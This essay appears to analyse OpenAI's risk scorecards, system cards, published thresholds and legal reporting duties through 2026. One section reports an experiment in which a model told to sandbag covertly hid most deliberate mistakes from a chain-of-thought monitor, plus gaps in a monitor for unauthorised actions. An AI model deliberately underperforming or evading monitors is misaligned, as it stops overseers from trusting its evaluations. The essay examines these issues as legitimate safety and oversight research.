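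OpenAI justified the release by saying that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the standard in Version 2 that Stein-Perlman had criticised as vague. It argued that defenders needed the model to find and fix flaws before attackers did. It also tested its older safeguards retrospectively and concluded that they would have prevented the Hugging Face breach if they had been switched on.

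The system card summarises an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision. OpenAI left out details that could help attackers. It also did not publish the recommendation, say whether anyone in the group disagreed, or estimate how much risk remained. It did list some gaps in the monitor for unauthorised actions. The monitor may miss bad behaviour or react too late, it does not cover one of the interfaces developers use, and for some requests it can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation.

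### The same decision under the beta

Under the beta, the decisions to keep developing Astra and to release it would have depended on its post-mitigation level, which the scorecard would have shown. Version 2 has no post-mitigation levels, so the September card rates only Astra's capabilities.

| Decision | What the beta required | What OpenAI published for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Continue development | A post-mitigation level of High or lower | A description of stricter controls, with some training paused until they were in place |
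| Release the model | A post-mitigation level of Medium or lower | A statement that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |

Under the old rule, OpenAI would have had to make a more specific claim. In the beta, a model with Medium cybersecurity risk could make attackers much more productive but could not find high-value exploits against hardened targets unaided. Outsiders could have tested whether the public version of Astra fit that description, but they have no comparable way to test whether a risk is "sufficiently" small.

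OpenAI restarted its large paused training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. Under the beta's rule on development, it would first have needed a post-mitigation rating of High for the model.

The beta framework might have been unworkable for Astra. If the Safety Advisory Group had again set the pre- and post-mitigation risk levels equal out of caution, OpenAI could have neither released Astra nor developed it further. To avoid this, the group would have had to start lowering its ratings to account for safeguards just when the danger was greatest.

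A single post-mitigation label would also have described the product badly, because different customers get different versions. An accurate scorecard would have needed a separate row for each kind of access. With its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required an exploit to demonstrate a flaw; with Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. On simulated attacks of the kind companies commission to test their own defences, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

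### Ratings on the Deployment Safety Hub

OpenAI now publishes its system cards on a website called the Deployment Safety Hub, as web pages and PDFs. The Astra card opens with a summary of seven points, and the Critical rating is the first. A reader who wants the other ratings has to look further, because OpenAI gives all three in two sentences at the start of the Preparedness chapter, which begins on page 71 of the PDF. There is no table of levels like those of 2024, but a reader can make one from the 2026 cards:

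| Model | Date of rating | Cybersecurity | Biological and chemical | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 9 July | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Critical | High | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | Critical | High | Below High |

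GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating for self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gave OpenAI "kudos" for admitting this but did not expect its precautions to be enough when they mattered most.

OpenAI improved the layout in November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has the Preparedness chapter near the front, and in each category its headings separate the tests OpenAI used to assess High or Critical from "additional informational assessments". In 2024, readers mostly had to guess which tests counted towards a rating.

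The cards also include a dated change log, which GPT-4o's launch page lacked. In the Astra card's log, OpenAI recorded removing a confusing chart on 9 September and correcting health scores on 22 September because of a faulty test set-up.

### Which thresholds are public

OpenAI did not share its biology thresholds with METR in 2025, but the September 2026 card gives a numerical "indicative threshold" for each of the eight biology tests behind Astra's rating. An adjusted score counts refusals as correct answers, so that safety training does not hide what the model knows.

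| Test for High | Threshold | Astra's score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Readers can now see how OpenAI got from test results to a rating, and how much depends on the adjustment. Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, ten short of the threshold, and passed only because OpenAI counted another 16 as correct. OpenAI based the thresholds on human experts' scores. For three of the tests, it used the 80th percentile or an estimate of it, and for tacit knowledge it used the experts' most common answers.

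OpenAI also published thresholds for the four tests it uses to look for Critical ability in biology, in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. Astra fell short of all four, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 on the closest and missing the others by much more. These thresholds are less firm than the ones for High. OpenAI set them after internal discussion and consultation with 14 outside experts, but it called them preliminary and expects to revise them. Because they are published, the public will be able to see if OpenAI changes them after a model comes close.

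The September card gives no such numbers for cybersecurity. OpenAI quoted the definition of Critical, described its evidence and stated its conclusion. This may be reasonable, since breaking into a real, well-protected system is better evidence than a high score on a set of puzzles. OpenAI also retired its internal capture-the-flag tasks because newer models all score too high for the tasks to distinguish between them. Even so, a future model could fall just short of Critical without outsiders knowing how close it came.

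OpenAI did not publish its indicative threshold for High in self-improvement. Astra fixed 32 of 41 bugs (78.05%) from OpenAI's own research, which OpenAI said was below the threshold, so the threshold must be at least 33 bugs. The other self-improvement tests have no stated thresholds.

#### Can the tests still be trusted?

Reviewers have begun to worry more about whether the scores reflect what models can do than about secret thresholds. Models increasingly recognise tests and could in principle do badly on them on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz raised this concern about GPT-6.2's biology results. He doubted that the models were Critical in biology, but was not confident. In *GPT-5.6*, his review of the July card, he had also complained that OpenAI leaves out much that Anthropic includes in its cards.

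OpenAI found some evidence for this worry when it told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's chain of thought caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The UK institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not have time to finish testing whether it could do so during long tasks.

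Astra hid its reasoning in these experiments because OpenAI told it to, and nothing in the card shows it lowering its own Preparedness scores unprompted. The possibility of such sandbagging matters most for ratings that place a model *below* a threshold. Astra's low scores on the Critical biology tests are therefore harder to rely on than the browser exploit that supports its Critical rating, because it could not have faked the exploit. OpenAI ran several of the biology tests on a version trained not to refuse and got similar results, which makes refusals an unlikely explanation for the low scores but does not rule out sandbagging.

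### What the law now requires

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it meets new laws. The document is OpenAI's formal safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and a public summary of the framework it needs under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

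OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers of risk. In cybersecurity, Tier 3 has almost the same wording as Critical, and Tier 1 covers roughly what the beta called Low and Medium. The framework also brings back two subjects that OpenAI had dropped from its tracked categories in 2025. The first is nuclear and radiological threats, although the upper tiers describe only biological and chemical ones. The second is "harmful manipulation", the closest match to the old persuasion category. It has no tiers because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand.

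The new framework also covers much smaller harms than Version 2, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI promised to apply "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but did not say how large they would be. Stein-Perlman had wanted such a margin in Version 2.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model, with a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. This makes compulsory part of what the scorecard offered:

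| The beta's pledge | The duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| A risk level for each category | A summary of results, with no prescribed levels |
| Levels before and after mitigations | None |
| Frequent updates | A report for each new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Independent audits | Disclosure of how far outside evaluators took part, but no duty to use them |

A developer that redacts its report must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. OpenAI did not promise to do this in Version 2. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own published framework. OpenAI named the Frontier Governance Framework as its published framework, so it faces a legal risk if it breaks the commitments there, which it did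 not face with the beta's pledge.

California's law defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it would not cover a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below that threshold. The Preparedness Framework does not have this gap because OpenAI applies it according to what a model can do. OpenAI gave no training computation in the Astra card, so readers cannot use the card to check whether the model exceeds the threshold.

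In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a national framework based on state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology listed California's law, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the models for that framework.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each covered model, but publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. OpenAI has committed to considering at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if a model's abilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

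## What the labels conveyed and what they left out

Between August 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI published seven scorecards that gave a level for each category. All the models were Medium overall.

| Model | Date of card | CBRN | Cybersecurity | Persuasion | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 August 2024 | Low (biology only) | Low | Medium | Low |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
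| o1 | 5 December 2024 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Deep research | 25 February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No High or Critical rating appears in the scorecards. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below after mitigations, a rule it printed under the ratings on its web pages for o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. A released model's post-mitigation rating could therefore only be Low or Medium, although the scale had four levels. A High rating could have appeared in the pre-mitigation column.

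Across the scorecards for GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, o3-mini and deep research, a category's label could have changed from one model to the next 16 times. It changed three times, when CBRN rose from Low to Medium in September, autonomy in January and cybersecurity in February. Persuasion stayed at Medium throughout.

Readers learned much more from the category labels than they would have from the overall rating alone. All seven scorecards have the same overall rating, but 17 of the 21 possible pairs differ in at least one category. GPT-4o and Operator match each other in every category. So do o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4.5, although OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 did worse than o1 on most of its Preparedness tests.

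### What "Low" covered in cybersecurity

The professional capture-the-flag tasks show how far test results could move under one label.

| Model and card | Professional tasks solved | Attempts per task | Rounds of tool use | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 10 | 30 | Low |
| o1-preview, September card | 7% | 12 | 60 | Low |
| o1-preview, December card | 16% | 12 | 60 | Low |
| o1 | 13% | 12 | 60 | Low |
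| o3-mini | 21% | 12 | 60 | Low |
| Deep research without browsing | 47% | 12, chosen from 16 | Not given | Medium |

The score went from 1% to 21% before the label changed. Part of that increase came from changes in method. Going from ten attempts to twelve would not have added much. For example, a model that solves a task in 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of solving it within ten attempts and 46% within twelve. Changes to the tasks and tools may have mattered more. The same o1-preview model gained about nine points between September and December.

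That is slightly more than the eight points separating o1 from o3-mini, so those two scores alone do not show that o3-mini was the better hacker. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI warned that the older models' scores came from slightly older versions of the tasks and were "for reference only". It had updated fewer than 10% of the challenges, to fix bugs and start-up problems. The 20-point rise from GPT-4o to o3-mini is more than twice o1-preview's gain, so it probably includes a real improvement.

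Low was still a defensible label for o3-mini, which failed 79% of the professional tasks. But a policymaker who followed only the labels would have seen no change for six months and then a jump to Medium.

### Too few levels

Rating scales are known to obscure differences between risks. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox analysed grids that combine ratings of a hazard's frequency and severity into a single rating. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and sometimes gives the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

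*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both leaks would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the first would be rated a Medium risk and the second a High risk. Yet the first leak spills 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

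Cox's analysis predates OpenAI, but his point about lost detail applies to the scorecards. The arithmetic behind the fuel example does not, because OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do and do not include a separate estimate of how often people would misuse it. The scorecards also produced at least one doubtful ordering, since OpenAI rated o3-mini above o1 for autonomy although o1 solved more software problems with the same public tools. OpenAI's choice of test tools caused this, not the coarseness of the scale.

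Because the levels left out likelihood, readers also could not compare them across categories. The framework did not indicate whether Medium for persuasion was as dangerous as Medium for CBRN, but the two counted equally in the overall rating. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had declared its "risk appetite", meaning the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. The federation wanted developers to state this in numbers but acknowledged that there was no standard scientific method for measuring catastrophic risk from AI.

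A finer scale, such as the decimals Mowshowitz proposed in 2023, would have shown more of the movement in cybersecurity, but it would also have been more sensitive to changes in the tests. If OpenAI had split Low in two at 10% of professional tasks, GPT-4o would have been in the lower half and o3-mini in the upper half. But o1-preview would have moved from the lower half in September to the upper half in December without any change in the model. More levels help only if the tests stay the same or the developer explains what it changed.

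### What a reader needs to check a label

Critics also complained that OpenAI hid how it turned test results into risk levels, and adding more levels would not have fixed that. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion "borderline medium", which was more precise than the scale required, but outsiders could not see the thresholds behind the rating. Operator's Low rating for autonomy was as coarse as any other label, but readers could check it because OpenAI had published the rule it used, a score above 10% on all the main tasks.

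To check a label, a reader needs the threshold, the test results, a human score for comparison, the version of the model that OpenAI tested, and the reasoning that connects the results to the level. OpenAI supplied some of these much more often than others.

| What a reader needs | Where OpenAI supplied it | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Operator's autonomy rating; GPT-6 Astra's biology rating | The other scorecard ratings; Astra's cybersecurity and self-improvement ratings |
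| Test results | Most ratings from o1-preview onward | GPT-4o's biology trial, shown only in a chart; o1-preview's chemistry tests |
| Human baseline | Persuasion for GPT-4o and the o-series; several biology tests from o1 onward | Hacking tasks; most of o1-preview's biology tests |
| Version tested | o1-preview, o3-mini and deep research | GPT-4o outside biology; o1 until two weeks after release |
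| Reasoning from results to level | Operator's and o3-mini's autonomy ratings; expert reviews of o1; Astra's biology rating | GPT-4o's biology rating; GPT-4.5's persuasion rating |

Thresholds appeared least often. In the deep research card, OpenAI wrote that it compared the model's hacking score with "the thresholds established by the Preparedness Framework". The published framework has no numerical thresholds for that score, so OpenAI must have had a separate rule for converting hacking scores into risk levels.

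The federation warned that, because safeguards are costly, a developer that does not follow the spirit of its policy has an incentive to interpret ambiguous thresholds in its own favour. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025), a paper about AI systems for hacking, similarly describes the framework as "self-policed and self-defined" and warns that business interests could influence the ratings. It also describes the framework as untested, which is harder to accept because OpenAI had published seven scorecards by then. However, no one had tested whether an outsider with the same evidence would have chosen the same levels.

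OpenAI reported many more test results after GPT-4o, but readers could easily overestimate their precision. For o3-mini and deep research, it calculated 95% confidence intervals for single-attempt scores by resampling the model's attempts at a fixed set of tasks. These intervals account for chance variation in the attempts but not in the choice of tasks, and OpenAI warned that they could be too narrow for small sets. If a model always solves the same 20 tasks out of 100, this method gives an interval of zero width, although a new sample of 100 similar tasks could produce a score eight points higher or lower. The hacking ratings also relied on success within 12 attempts, a measure that the description of the intervals does not cover.

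Expert scores made the later biology results easier to interpret, but OpenAI changed some of them between cards. In December 2024, it put the expert consensus on the open-ended ProtocolQA test at 57%. Eight weeks later, the o3-mini card listed it as 54%, although the median expert's score was still 42%. On the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI replaced the median expert score of 57% with the 80th percentile score of 63%. These changes don't seem to have affected any rating, but readers comparing the cards had to work out for themselves whether a difference came from the models or the baselines.

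OpenAI described its hacking tasks as high-school, college or professional level but did not report how humans scored on them. According to the deep research card, an in-house expert decided which skill level each task required. Readers therefore could not tell whether solving 21% of the professional tasks was close to a working hacker's performance or far below it.

Six weeks after clarifying which version of o1 it had tested, OpenAI included a section on versions in the o3-mini card from the start. It said that external red-teaming and two persuasion tests had used a near-final version, and that "all other evaluations are on the final model". But later in the card, it said that the 61% score on SWE-bench Verified came from a non-final version. The section on versions was therefore wrong about the card's most important score, which had raised autonomy to Medium for the first time.

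OpenAI usually explained each rating in one or two sentences, and the quality of these explanations varied. The expert reviews of o1 were among the clearest because the reviewers used the framework's own levels. OpenAI named the test that decided o3-mini's autonomy rating, but it published no test that counted towards GPT-4.5's Medium rating for persuasion.

### Grading the reports

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard for reporting this kind of evidence in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, then listed 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests. The standard was partly based on an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti, a co-author who had criticised o1-preview's biology rating.

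Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. On thresholds, the developer must at minimum explain whether a score would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For full credit, it must give the score ranges and say whether it set them before running the test. If the developer tested only an earlier version of the model, it must estimate how much the released version's abilities differ. OpenAI gave no such estimate for o1 and said only that its earlier results still applied.

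Under the standard, developers should also provide some information outside the five-part check, including a sample question, how they tried to bring out the model's abilities, how much time they had to interpret the results, and any notable disagreements about them. The last two would have been particularly useful for GPT-4o, since it was journalists who revealed the hurried testing and the dispute over persuasion.

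McCaslin and colleagues also found a possible problem with OpenAI's pre-mitigation tests. In the o1 card, the version with safety training scored higher than the version without it on two chemical and biological tests. They suggested that training a model not to refuse may make it less capable. On the open-ended ProtocolQA test, o3-mini also scored higher with mitigations (23%) than without them (18%). OpenAI needed to test both versions because the unmitigated one, which was supposed to represent the worst case, sometimes scored lower.

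STREAM measures only how well a developer reports its tests. A company could meet every criterion with badly designed tests or a dangerous model, provided that outsiders could see the faults. The standard applies to sets of test questions and excludes red-teaming and experiments on how much a model helps people, which provided some of OpenAI's best evidence on biology.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used the STREAM standard, which all three had helped to write, to grade reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usually two of them graded each test independently, and then all three settled disagreements together. They showed their assessments to the companies before finalising them, and acknowledged that others could reasonably grade some criteria differently.

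The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for the open-ended ProtocolQA test, but only 8 of 22 for an important test, the long written questions about biological threats. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's. OpenAI therefore reported its tests about as well as its main competitors or better.

These grades do not apply directly to the scorecards, because OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* did not contain one. But OpenAI had used both graded tests while it was still publishing scorecards, and the grades show that dropping the labels was not enough to make the evidence complete.

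None of the three reports included a sample question, fully described elicitation, or stated which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. OpenAI's Version 2 framework describes "indicative thresholds" that signal when a model may have reached a dangerous level, and Reed and colleagues urged the company to share them. They did not insist on binding cut-offs, because developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. Eleven months later, OpenAI published such thresholds for biology in its report on GPT-6 Astra.

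Reed and colleagues also showed how a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a set of virology questions from the research group SecureBio, when asked to choose a single correct answer. SecureBio later tested them on a harder version, in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. OpenAI had also used the easier format for o3-mini and deep research, so those scores may understate the differences between models as well.

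### The case for short labels

OpenAI designed the levels to trigger decisions, and a coarse scale can be enough for that. To decide whether it needs stronger safeguards, a company has to know if a model has crossed the threshold, but the model's distance from the threshold matters less. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. The Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra had larger consequences before and after the model's release.

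This defence works less well for the scorecards, because all 28 of their category ratings were Low or Medium and the framework treated those two levels alike. OpenAI also sometimes acted without changing a label. It rated o3-mini Low for cybersecurity, yet the new mitigations it listed for the model included monitoring and disrupting hackers. It described these measures as "specifically addressing risk increases".

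One advantage of the Low and Medium labels was that people outside the field could use them. The o3-mini system card is more than 30 pages long, but OpenAI's web page for it began with the four ratings, the scale, and the two rules for release and further development. The Decoder and Axios used the labels in accurate news reports.

The simple web panel did not define the levels, so readers had to guess what Medium meant. Firstpost's headline about bioweapons shows how much a label could be exaggerated. A short definition beside each label would have helped without making the panel much longer.

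Defenders can also point out that from August 2024, OpenAI published evidence with the labels, which is why Righetti could dispute the biology rating in such detail. Sometimes the text showed a change that the label did not. The biology rating was Medium in September 2024 and in the following January and February, but the wording changed. In September, OpenAI wrote that creating a biological threat takes laboratory skills that the models "cannot replace". In January, it wrote "cannot yet replace". In February, it warned that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices.

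Readers could also find large changes in test results in the text. In the simulated fraud test MakeMePay, the unmitigated o3-mini received a payment in 79% of conversations, compared with about 24% for o1 in December. It collected only 9% of the available money, and OpenAI did not count the test towards the rating, so the result does not show that the Medium rating was wrong. But anyone who read beyond the label could see the increase and judge how much it mattered. Readers could not do this for GPT-4o between May and August 2024, when OpenAI had published only its conclusions.

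The argument that some details are too dangerous to publish is strongest for the tests themselves. Questions about biological weapons could help someone build one, and published tasks can stop working as tests. Deep research found solutions to some of the hacking tasks online, so OpenAI planned new private tests. Even so, a developer can usually share a sample. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI included a question and answer from a test of practical laboratory knowledge that did not count towards the rating. McCaslin and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details, such as the name of a pathogen, from published examples.

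The risk of helping an attacker does not explain why OpenAI withheld its thresholds. Knowing that a model needs 80% on a test to count as High does not help anyone make a weapon, and OpenAI published that number in 2026. It had a much better reason to withhold the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into.

For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give the details to an independent body, which provides a statement for the published report. They wrote the standard for chemical and biological tests but expected it to extend easily to cybersecurity. With Astra, an outside institute could have examined the two targets and stated publicly whether they were protected well enough to fit the definition of Critical, without naming them.
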